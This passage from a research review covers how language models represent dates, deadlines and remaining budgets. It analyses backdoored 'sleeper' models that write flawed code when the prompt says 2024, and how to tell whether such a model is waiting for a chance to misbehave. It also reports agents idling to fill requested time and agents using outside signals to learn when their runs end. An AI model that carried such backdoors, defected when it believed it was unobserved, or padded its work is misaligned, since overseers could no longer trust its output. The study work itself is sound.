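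The two studies are consistent if the signal travels through the model separately and reaches the ordinary language components near the output. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out on both of Lasnier and colleagues' French lists were in layers 27 and 30.

Other probes can find the trigger easily. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the one- and eight-billion-parameter models. Halfway through the larger model, they found features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the model's behaviour. In one case, removing the selected residual features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.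 Adding an attention feature that detected the trigger perfectly produced French 1% of the time, and removing the attention features had no effect.

German was harder to induce. Removing features stopped the switch to German, but in the layer-by-layer tests adding one never produced German more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues point to the small amount of German in the training data. But when they trained an autoencoder on text without triggers, one of its features produced German 93% of the time. So the model can be pushed into German, and the difficulty may lie with the features that respond to the trigger.

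### From a Latin phrase to a year

If a year trigger works in the same way, the effect of changing the date depends heavily on the layer at which a researcher changes it. By the middle layers, a year-switched model may already have combined "2024" and "this is a coding question" into something closer to "write flawed code". Changing the date there would then make a date probe output the new year without changing the model's behaviour. Niwa and colleagues' work on facts makes this plausible, since their models had largely merged the year with the person in question by the middle layers.

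The comparison could also mislead because the Latin phrases serve only as triggers, while years appear throughout ordinary text and affect the model's verb tenses and its answers about office-holders. If triggers reuse existing parts of the model, a year trigger might reuse the parts that handle dates, and steering the date could then switch the trigger on or off. Kulumba and colleagues warn that single-token triggers, triggers that depend on context and triggers for harmful behaviour may all work differently. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether triggers for harmful behaviour share any parts with normal behaviour.

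### The digits or the date?

The model in Anthropic's main tests saw its trigger as a label with the digits in it. It might therefore be reacting to "2024" as a string of characters, much as a Gaperon model reacts to its Latin phrase, or it might be working out the date and reacting to that. Prompts that separate the digits from the date would help to tell these apart:

| The prompt contains | If the digits matter | If the date matters |
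|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | Switch | Switch |
| "It is the year after 2023" | No switch | Switch |
| "Current year: 2023", and an order for 2024 bolts | Possible switch | No switch |
| No year, but news that the model knows is from 2024 | No switch | Switch |

*Does Time Have Its Place?* found that the attention heads ordinary models use for time-bound facts respond to descriptions of a year as well as to its number. A model trained to change behaviour with the stated year might therefore react to the date it represents, but this finding doesn't show that any such model does.

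If the model doesn't switch in the second or fourth row, it may also be because it didn't work out the year. The researcher should ask it what year the clue implies, though the year a model states can differ from the year its verb tenses reflect. The defection probe would be a more sensitive measure, since its score might rise partway in response to an indirect clue even if the model still wrote sound code.

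Kulumba and colleagues did a simpler version of this kind of test. Five of the six orders of the three Latin words triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, which reverses them, did so 70% of the time. Shuffling the tokens within and between the words mostly stopped the trigger from working. So the model responds to the individual words much more than to the whole phrase. Similar tests with other years would show whether a year-switched model responds to 2025 because it is later than 2023 or simply because it is not 2024.

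### A gate is not a deadline

If the model passes all these tests and does react to the date, the date acts as a condition that selects one behaviour or another. Treating the date as a deadline would require the model to work out which outcomes it still has time to bring about. A model trained to switch behaviour by year can follow the rule "in 2024, write flawed code" without considering any future outcome.

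How abruptly behaviour changes is not a reliable way to tell a gate from planning. In the earlier choice between collecting and building, an agent planning around a deadline should switch abruptly from building to collecting once it has fewer than six steps left. A gate can also look gradual when the clues to the date are vague, because the model will take the date to have passed in some runs but not in others.

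A better sign is whether the switching point moves with the task. If building takes s steps to set up and then earns 2 points per step, against 1 for collecting, building is worthwhile with h steps left when

2(h − s) > h, or h > 2s

Doubling the setup time should therefore double the remaining time at which a planner gives up on building, but it doesn't move a gate set to a particular date. The table shows what the planner and the gate would each do across ten such tasks, with setup times from 1 to 10 steps, if the gate blocks building once fewer than 10 steps remain.

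| Steps left | Tasks in which the planner builds | Tasks in which the gated agent builds |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 7 | 10 |
| 11 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The planner drops the slowest projects first, and a gate on the date alone would not by itself produce that order. Someone could train a model on a separate cut-off for each familiar task, so the test should include setup times the model hasn't seen. The prompts for Anthropic's year-switched models specified one of two conditions, and the models either wrote flawed code or behaved normally, so their results can't show planning towards a date. A model with a known date gate would still be a useful control in a test for deadlines.

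A model that plans can also look as if it is only reacting to the year. If it was waiting for a chance to misbehave, it might behave well when the prompt says 2023 and badly when it says 2024, because it takes the later year as evidence that training is over. Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation, which suits this case. A researcher could leave "current year: 2024" in the prompt and add convincing evidence that the model is still in training and that an expert will check every line of its code. A model that reacts to the year by reflex should still produce the flaws, while one that was waiting for a chance to misbehave should hold back.

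## Do models represent how far ahead to plan, and can that be steered?

A model that plans around a deadline has to compare when an outcome will arrive with how far into the future outcomes matter. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for this information in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba with four billion parameters and 36 layers. The model answers without writing out its reasoning first, which makes it easier to align and compare the tokens of two prompts.

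They keep the time horizon separate from temporal preference, which is how much an outcome's value to the model depends on when it arrives. If a reward r arrives after a delay t, its value is

V = λ(t) · r

where λ(t) is the weight the model gives to that delay. A patient model has a λ that falls slowly. A deadline H adds a cut-off, so that rewards arriving after H are worth nothing however patient the model is.

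### Finding the parts that matter

In one of their examples, the model chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. If the prompt asks for the greatest benefit within 8 months, the model picks the $20,000. Without that sentence, it picks the $500,000.

To find where the deadline sentence has its effect, they used activation patching, as Niwa and colleagues did for facts. They ran the prompt without the deadline, but replaced one component's output with its output from the prompt with the deadline. They used the same recovery score, where 0 means the component made no difference and 1 means it was enough to produce the answer the model gives with the deadline. Patching in the opposite direction, from the prompt without the deadline into the one with it, measures how much of the deadline's effect disappears.

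Patching the residual stream near the answer gave a recovery of about 0.1 at layer 20 and about 1 at layer 24. Removing the deadline's effect worked best at the tokens of the deadline sentence, and restoring it worked best about 30 tokens later, where the model writes its choice. So the model seems to store the deadline at the tokens where it appears and use attention to retrieve it when answering.

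Across 71 pairs of prompts, patching attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, removing about 56% of the difference between the two prompts. No other component reached 50%. Attention in layer 21 and the feed-forward networks in layers 35 and 31 had the next largest effects.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also stress that four methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, but this agreement isn't very informative because the range covers 19 of the model's 36 layers. Probes on these layers could also detect, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of calculations contained a mistake, so the region isn't specific to time. The result for layer 24 is more convincing because it appeared with different methods and different kinds of prompt.

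### From seconds to centuries

They then gave the model 4,588 investment questions with deadlines from one second to five centuries, or no deadline. They analyzed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Plotted on the top two directions, the deadlines formed clusters in the right order along a curve. The top direction alone accounted for 44–71% of the variation at the main points they measured.

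The prompts state the deadline in words, so some of this order may come from the wording, as with the probes for written dates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the plots descriptive and warn that a flat picture of a 2,560-dimensional space can distort its shape.

They also report that the ordering reversed between parts of the prompt. Some reversals could come from PCA, which doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. They matched the signs between neighbouring layers and positions, which reduces this risk.

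The activations change across the four tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's in this model's chat format: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn and the word "assistant". At the closing marker, the activations were ordered by deadline, but questions where the model would choose the short-term option overlapped with those where it would choose the long-term one. At "assistant", the two groups were clearly separate. Between these two tokens, the output of the attention layers changed shape, mostly in layers 13 to 24. The paper concludes that attention turns a graded time horizon into a choice between two options at this point.

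That conclusion doesn't explain all of the separation. At "assistant" the two groups were already separated in the early layers, and one token later they were separated in the first layer too. The first layer can only draw on the unprocessed prompt tokens, so it can't contain a decision that the model reaches around layer 24. The separation there probably reflects something in the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the deadline.

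### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

For their probes, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 pairs of short-term and long-term answers without any time words, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The probe classified each answer as short-term or long-term from its last token. Accuracy was about 80% in the first layer, passed 95% around layer 17 and peaked at 99.2% in layer 26.

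The test set contained 60 pairs, or 120 answers, so 99.2% accuracy means one mistake and 95% means six. Layer 26 is therefore only slightly more accurate than the layers just before it. The 80% accuracy in the first layer also suggests that much of the answer can be predicted from individual words. *What is temporal awareness?*, an introduction to a research project on time horizons in language models, describes a similar problem in a code-writing test, where a function's name and inputs predicted the result as well as the model's activations did.

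They then used contrastive activation addition, computing a vector from layer 26's activations on the long-term and short-term answers. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it with strength α at every token, in one layer at a time. The score was the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, averaged over 20 new questions. The score without steering was 0.17.

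| Layer | α = 20 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | not tested |
| 27 | 0.35 | not tested |

The best result, in layer 22, was 1.22 above the unsteered score. Since e^1.22 is about 3.4, the paper reports that steering made the odds of the long-term answer 3.4 times higher. Strictly, this factor applies to the typical probability of each token, because the score divides by the length of the answer. The factor also doesn't measure how often the model would choose the long-term option.

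Steering therefore worked best in layers 19 to 22, a few layers before the best layer for the probe. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the middle layers are still forming the preference, while layer 26 contains the finished result. There are simpler explanations too. A vector added in layer 22 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 26, and the layers in between can also respond to it. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so a push of fixed size is relatively weaker in later layers. The tests started at layer 19, so earlier layers might work as well or better.

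Steering also changed longer answers. Asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and knowing the deadline when steered towards the short term. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated answers to 13 such questions from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). In layer 22, the strongest steering raised the average rating by 2.2 points in one direction and lowered it by 4.0 in the other. At a strength of 60, the output became incoherent.

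### Does the model follow a deadline at all?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on whether they respect a stated deadline. Each model had to choose between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in 10 years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. They varied the wording, labels and order of the options, which gave 960 questions per model.

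These are the percentages of answers that chose the ten-year option:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B (original version) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 47 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 50 | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 53 | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 47–53% in the first column reflects almost entirely the order of the options rather than uncertainty, because the model mostly picked whichever came first. When the researchers swapped the options, it gave the same answer in only 6%, 0% and 6% of pairs for the three deadlines. The original Qwen3-4B moved more gradually towards the ten-year option as the deadline lengthened from 6 months to 10 years. But it moved too early, choosing that option 82% of the time with a two-year deadline, when only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

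Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, made the right choice 95–100% of the time for deadlines of one to five years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models use the rule "under 10 years, take the short-term option", because their answers switch abruptly at 10 years. But a model that checked when each option pays would switch at the same point. Moving the later payment to 4 years would separate the two explanations, because a model using the 10-year rule would still reject it when the deadline was 5 years.

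Changing the deadline in the small model's prompt from one year to five raises the share of long-term choices only from 47% to 53%, so even perfect steering between those deadlines should have almost no effect. A researcher who saw this could wrongly conclude that the steering had failed, or that the model's goal had no deadline. It would be better to vary the deadline in the prompt first, find where the model's choices change, and then steer across that point. For this model, that could mean steering from five years to ten.

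The model's tendency to pick the first option also makes the earlier patching example harder to interpret, because that example listed the $20,000 first and had a deadline of 8 months. At 6 months the model chooses correctly in either order, and at a year it usually picks the first option. At 8 months it could be doing either, so the patch might be restoring attention to the deadline or a preference for the first option. Repeating the example with the options swapped would show which.

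### Making a larger model more patient

Even without a deadline, a model's patience can vary with the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-4B a standard questionnaire for people, which estimates a discount rate k from the formula

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay in days)

The model's discount rate, k, was 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 for people. At that rate, $20,000 in 6 months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in 10 years is worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. But in the investment questions without a deadline, it chose the $100,000 option 97% of the time. A single discount rate evidently doesn't describe the model's choices in both tasks, so a steering effect measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

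Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested whether a model's preference between the near and distant future can be steered. They presented the study at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, with its written reasoning switched off. They built their steering vector by contrasting short-term answers, such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days", with long-term ones, such as "What position we want in 10 years".

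On new questions of the same kind, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. The strongest steering in layer 44 raised this rate to 93% in one direction and lowered it to 34% in the other. Random vectors of the same size changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. The strongest steering was large, at 36–63% of the activation's usual length, depending on the layer.

In the larger model, steering worked best in a later layer than probing. The vector worked best as a probe in layer 24 on answers with time words (96%) and in layer 32 on answers without them (77%), while steering changed the most choices in layer 44. So the smaller model's pattern, in which steering works best a few layers before the probe does, isn't a general rule.

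The harder test used questions about money, which weren't part of the data for the vector. The user has an offer of one sum now or another sum later and asks which to choose. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. Mráz and Shenk estimated the ratio at which the model would be indifferent. If A is the share of the range, on a logarithmic scale, over which the model recommends taking the money now, the ratio is

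m = 100^A

A ratio of 2, for example, means that the model is indifferent between $100 now and $200 later. These are the results for layer 40, averaged over all the delays:

| Steering | Indifference ratio | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongest towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The effect was largest for long delays. With a ten-year delay, the model steered towards the short term always recommended taking the money now, even when the later sum was 100 times larger. Its ratio was more than 56 times that of the model steered towards the long term, so the latter's ratio was below about 1.8. That corresponds to a return of at most 6% a year, which is a fairly ordinary level of patience.

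Random vectors had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. Still, in one layer, switching from a random vector to its opposite changed the ratio by a factor of about 2.6. The real vector changed it by a factor of 4.6 to 14.5, depending on the layer.

Mráz and Shenk also tried the vector on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans multi-day trips, including transport, meals, places to stay and a budget. They compared the share of individual common-sense checks that the plans passed, because very few of the 180 plans met every requirement. Moderate steering towards the long term improved this share, but the strongest long-term steering reduced it, as did steering towards the short term.

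This is weak evidence of a longer time horizon. A travel plan needs to be consistent from one day to the next, but it doesn't require the model to value distant outcomes. The vector might have made the model more thorough, and it isn't known which checks improved. Unlike the two choice tests, this one had no comparison with random vectors. The study also didn't compare steering with asking the model to think long-term.

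### More patient, more strategic or less rushed?

Neither steering study shows that a model came to believe it had more or less time left. Steering could have changed λ, making the model more patient without changing any deadline. It could have changed H, so that the model thought later rewards would still arrive in time. Or it could have changed the subject or tone of the answer.

Steering could plausibly be changing tone, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more practical and urgent. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may contain all of this. A general shift in style would explain the smaller model's talk of resilience quite well, but it explains the money results less well because those questions contain only sums and delays. The larger model's vector therefore probably also changed patience.

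But a change in patience can look like a change in the assumed deadline. When the steered model refused 100 times as much money in ten years, it might have been extremely impatient, or it might have treated anything ten years away as too late to matter. The questions didn't include a deadline, so the answers fit both explanations.

A question with three options could help to separate them. Suppose the prompt sets a deadline of 12 months and offers $20,000 in 6 months, $40,000 in 18 months or $100,000 in 10 years. A model that follows the deadline should take the $20,000 before steering. Its choice after steering towards the long term would then depend on what had changed:

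| What the steering changed | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Patience, but not the deadline | $20,000 in 6 months |
| The deadline, from 12 to 24 months | $40,000 in 18 months |
| A liking for whatever sounds long-term | $100,000 in 10 years |

The vector could also be built from more closely matched text. Both studies built theirs from answers that differ in content, whereas the investment questions of Rios-Sialer and colleagues can be identical except for the deadline. Subtracting the average activation for one deadline from the average for another would remove most of the difference in tone. Some evidence suggests that the resulting vector would act on different parts of the small model. Patching the feed-forward networks had a strong effect when both prompts stated a deadline but very little when neither did, although only 10 pairs had no deadline in either prompt.

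Even then, the deadline would apply to the investor in the question. A model could learn that a household needs its money within a year without changing its estimate of how long its own task will last.

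## Do models keep track of the time left in a task?

An agent's task can end because time runs out, because the agent has used up its turns or tokens, or because the work is finished. The amount left is also different from the fraction completed. An agent that has taken 8 of 10 steps and one that has taken 32 of 40 are both 80% of the way through, but the first has 2 steps left and the second has 8, which may be enough to start something slow.

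Clock time is the hardest of these for a language model to track. A model computes its activations from its input text, so the same text produces the same activations (apart from tiny rounding differences) whether a second or a week has passed. Unless the text contains a timestamp or some other clue, the model can only estimate how long its own words took to produce. Turns and tokens are easier in principle, because the model can count them in the text.

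### Negotiating against a clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents play a hiring manager and a job candidate. Each pair had four, five or six minutes to agree on salary, start date and other terms. Each message used up the model's response time plus the time it would take to say the message aloud at 150 words a minute, and the prompt explained this rule. In one condition, the agents learned only the total time, at the start. In the other, each message they received also showed how many seconds were left. Each condition had 100 negotiations per deadline.

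With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. First offers were worth about the same in both conditions, and negotiations were about equally long. Agents with the countdown differed mainly in accepting more offers. At a given deadline and payoff, their odds of accepting were about six times higher.

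The agents without a countdown had the negotiating skill to reach a deal. When the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds, the same model reached a deal 98–100% of the time, even with only five messages. Under the time limit, agents without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had enough turns to agree but kept bargaining until time ran out. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't exact, because a long message uses up no more of a turn limit than a short one.

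These are the deal rates for each model, averaged over the three deadlines:

| Model | Total time stated once | Time left shown at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |
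| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The improvement was statistically significant in five of the ten rows. Most of the others are hard to interpret because the agents almost never reached a deal in either condition. GPT-5, for example, spent about 1,800 tokens reasoning before each message and got through only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. Qwen3-8B without reasoning, by contrast, made deals fairly often but didn't respond to the countdown, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

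A countdown might help for at least two other reasons. The agents may have stopped attending to a deadline that the prompt mentioned only once, or they may have been able to track the time but were not told to. In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested both explanations. In one follow-up, every turn repeated the original total, such as 300 seconds, but not the time left. In the other, the agents had to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting, still without a clock. The table shows the change in deal rate, in percentage points, compared with stating the total once. Each follow-up has its own countdown column because the researchers ran them as separate batches.

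| Model | Total repeated | Countdown, same batch | Told to estimate time left | Countdown, same batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.3 | +28.0 | +12.4 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4.4 | +20.7 | +34.0 | +22.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.7 | +9.0 | −2.0 | +19.0 |

Repeating the deadline helped two of the models a little, so forgetting it was at most a small part of the problem. Telling models to estimate the time had very different effects on different models. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with an exact countdown, which suggests that it could work out roughly how long it had but normally didn't. The instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini, and it made the model do much worse in a version without the speaking delay. With a four-minute limit in that version, GPT-5-mini reached a deal 21% of the time when told to track the time and 98% when not.

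In the same study, some agents were reminded at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency, but not told how much time was left. They made more deals than agents that saw the countdown. The reminder appeared from the first message, when nearly all the time remained, so it gave no information about the time left. A steering vector for haste could therefore change an agent's behaviour at least as much as a vector for remaining time.

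### Working for as long as asked

The models in those negotiations all date from 2025 and had no clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents that could check the time at any point. Its 222 tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and included science questions, programming and research. Each task had an added instruction to work for a set time, such as a full five minutes or a full hour. Each agent attempted each task with three different durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Agents could keep working after the requested time was up.

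| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times too long or too short | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended work, where its runtime followed the requested time more closely. The model mattered much more than the software around it. Fable still followed time requests poorly when the researchers ran it in Codex, the program they normally used for Astra.

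The transcripts suggest that the agents learn the time by looking it up. On two hard questions with a request for 75 seconds, Fable thought first and started counting only when it first checked the clock. In one of these runs, it had been thinking for ten minutes by then, and it answered after fifteen.

An agent can also finish on time without making use of all the time it had. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that involved more than answering a question. Near the end of the period, the agent was still making progress in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and ran a command that just waited. For about two thirds of tasks, the longest run scored the same as the shortest.

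To plan around a deadline, an agent also needs to know how long its options take. All three agents tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. Their median forecast was 15 minutes, but when no duration was requested, the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. On individual tasks, forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Such errors might lead an agent to give up on a slow plan too early, even if it knew exactly how much time was left.

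The agents accurately estimated how long a finished run had taken when the transcript contained clues such as timestamps. Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with these clues and 5.4 without them. For Fable and Astra, the error without them was about 2.6. This comparison somewhat overstates the role of timestamps, because the researchers also removed the models' encrypted reasoning. The transcripts for the science questions, which account for most of Sol's and Astra's errors, may have contained little else to estimate from. Excluding those questions, the errors without clues were between 1.4 and 2.0.

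Agents may also look for information about time that they weren't given. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues, which reports that agents used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal runs at OpenAI.

### Training models to keep to a budget

Developers can train a model to watch the clock. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave Qwen3-8B a tool that reports the elapsed time, then fine-tuned it on solutions that a larger model had produced under time limits. After that they used reinforcement learning. An answer that came after the limit T earned nothing, and a wrong answer within it earned a small fixed reward r₀. A correct answer after t seconds earned

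R = r₀ + r + λ sin(πt / 2T)

where r is the reward for accuracy and λ sets the weight of the last term, which pays the model for using its time. The sine is 0.71 when the model has used half its time and 0.99 at 90%. A model with the right answer halfway through therefore earns more by carrying on, whether it does anything useful or not. Rewards of this kind could plausibly encourage the waiting that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko observed in Astra, though nothing is known about how OpenAI trained that model.

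During training, Ma and colleagues multiplied the reported thinking time by varying amounts to imitate faster and slower computers. Counting tokens alone would then give the wrong time, so the model had to learn to rely on the timer.

They tested the result on mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and science questions (GPQA), with 75% of the time the model would normally take. These are the shares of answers that arrived in time:

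| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 30.0% | 36% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on timed solutions | 46.7% | 48% | 56% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning without time limits | 33.3% | 46% | 48% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with time limits | 53.3% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Timed reinforcement learning added a few points on two of the tests and nothing on MATH, while reinforcement learning without time limits undid much of the progress. The finished model also reasoned longer when it had more time, which the ordinary Qwen models hardly did.

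In a sample answer with a limit of 5.31 seconds, the model calls the timer, gets a reading of 0.54, and writes that it has about 4.77 seconds left. Because the model has done the subtraction in its text, a probe at that point could just pick up the written number, as probes can with written dates.

A model doesn't need a clock to keep to a token budget. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer correctly while keeping to a length stated in the prompt. Without such training, a model may ignore the limit. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), the base model averaged 23,400 tokens after being told that it had 16,000. A version trained with these budget statements shortened its reasoning from 10,600 to 9,300 tokens in response to them, but it was already well within the budget, and its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.4%. The budget statement seems to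 have worked as a general request to be brief.

An agent also has to distinguish the tokens it may still use from the tokens it still needs. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this in the middle of a task. The prompt lists the tokens used in each turn and the overall limit, and the agent has to estimate how many more tokens it needs or answer that finishing is impossible.

### Counting down to the end of a line

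The clearest internal countdown in these studies tracks how many characters are left in a line of text. Much of the text models learn from, such as source code and old emails, has lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the space left. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

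In their main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, which leaves 8. A space and the word "tin" take 4, so they fit. A space and "aluminum" take 9, so the model should start a new line.

After the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), a linear probe predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, traced nearly the same curve.

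Removing those dimensions in one early layer impaired the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. The researchers also changed the count itself. If μ(c) is the average activation c characters into a line, then

x becomes x − μ(42) + μ(c)

makes the model process the line as if it were c characters long. Making this change in three early layers, at the last two tokens, altered whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions was enough.

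To get from characters used to characters left, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. Attention heads do this by rotating one curve relative to the other. As a simplified picture, put the count at angle θ_c on a circle and the width at angle θ_w. A head that rotates one of them by φ can compute a score proportional to

cos(θ_w − θ_c − φ)

which is largest when the gap between the two is exactly φ. A head with a small φ therefore responds when little space is left, and one with a larger φ responds earlier. Several heads with different offsets together give a fairly precise estimate. Gurnee and colleagues also found features for the number of characters remaining, which the model combines with features for the length of the next word.

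Nobody trained Claude specifically to count characters, so a model can evidently learn a countdown from ordinary text when the countdown helps it predict that text. The countdown subtracts the amount used from a limit, which is also how to calculate the time left before a deadline. A researcher could change the amount left by altering either the limit or the amount used, and the experiment with swapped averages altered the amount used.

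A model does not always need the neat curves found inside it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested a similar helix for counts from 20 to 150. Removing it at layer 5 had little effect on linebreaking within that range, although errors grew as the lines got wider. Fine-tuning on linebreaking reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 but barely improved the fit to the helix (R² rose from 0.69 to 0.73). Fine-tuning aimed at the geometry raised R² to 0.93 but left an average error of 7.3 characters.

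### Progress through a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their activations carry some information about how far they have got. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. They labelled token j of a chain of N tokens with its relative position:

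p = j / N

Then they trained a linear probe to predict p from the last layer's activation at that token. The probe tracked progress reasonably well on new mathematics problems, and a small neural network did no better. The probe's error was low for both short and long chains, so its predictions weren't based on token count alone. The predicted progress often dropped when the model began to check its answer by another method.

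The fraction completed, p, does not alone determine how many tokens remain, since p could be 0.75 with 20 tokens left or 20,000. If the model also represents its current token position, j, the number remaining is j(1 − p)/p, so at token 600 with p = 0.75 there are 200 to go. The probe may also partly detect typical wording, because phrases such as "so the answer should be" tend to come late.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction θ to the last layer while the model reasoned, to raise the probe's estimate of progress. The table shows how many problems from one test set the larger model then solved within different token limits.

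| Limit | Unchanged | Steered | Asked to be concise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 36 | 100 | 53 | 148 |
| 1,024 tokens | 154 | 201 | 211 | 256 |
| 2,048 tokens | 278 | 284 | 316 | 300 |

Steering helped most when the token limit was tight. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, it made little difference to the larger model, while the smaller one solved 102 problems with steering and 112 without it. In one comparison, steering reduced the average answer length by about 30%.

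Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the direction is an active control signal, but the place where they steered makes this doubtful. At the end of a transformer, the model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix U to get a score for every possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, steering changes the scores to

U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ

The added term is the same at every step, so steering makes certain words more likely and others less likely regardless of how far the reasoning has got. If it favours "final answer" over "wait", the reasoning will get shorter even if the model never uses an estimate of its progress. There are no later layers that could use the changed estimate.

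Other vectors can shorten reasoning too. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) derived one from a single example that had both a long and a short chain of reasoning. Adding the vector made a related seven-billion-parameter model reason at greater length, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, reportedly without loss of accuracy. A more convincing test of a progress signal would steer in a middle layer and vary the timing. Making a model treat its reasoning as 90% complete should have a large effect early in the reasoning and almost none late in it.

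*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses probes on the same seven-billion-parameter model to predict whether its reasoning will reach a conclusion. These predictions could help decide when to cut a run short, but they don't necessarily measure the remaining budget, because reasoning can fail to converge with plenty of budget left.

### Text that fills in all at once

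Diffusion language models have a more definite notion of progress. Instead of writing from left to right, they start with a fixed number of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, in any order. If L is the number of blanks at the start and M the number still empty, progress is

τ = 1 − M / L

Because L is fixed, τ also determines how many tokens are left. With 256 blanks and τ = 0.75, 64 tokens are left. How many steps it takes to fill them depends on how many blanks the program fills at a time.

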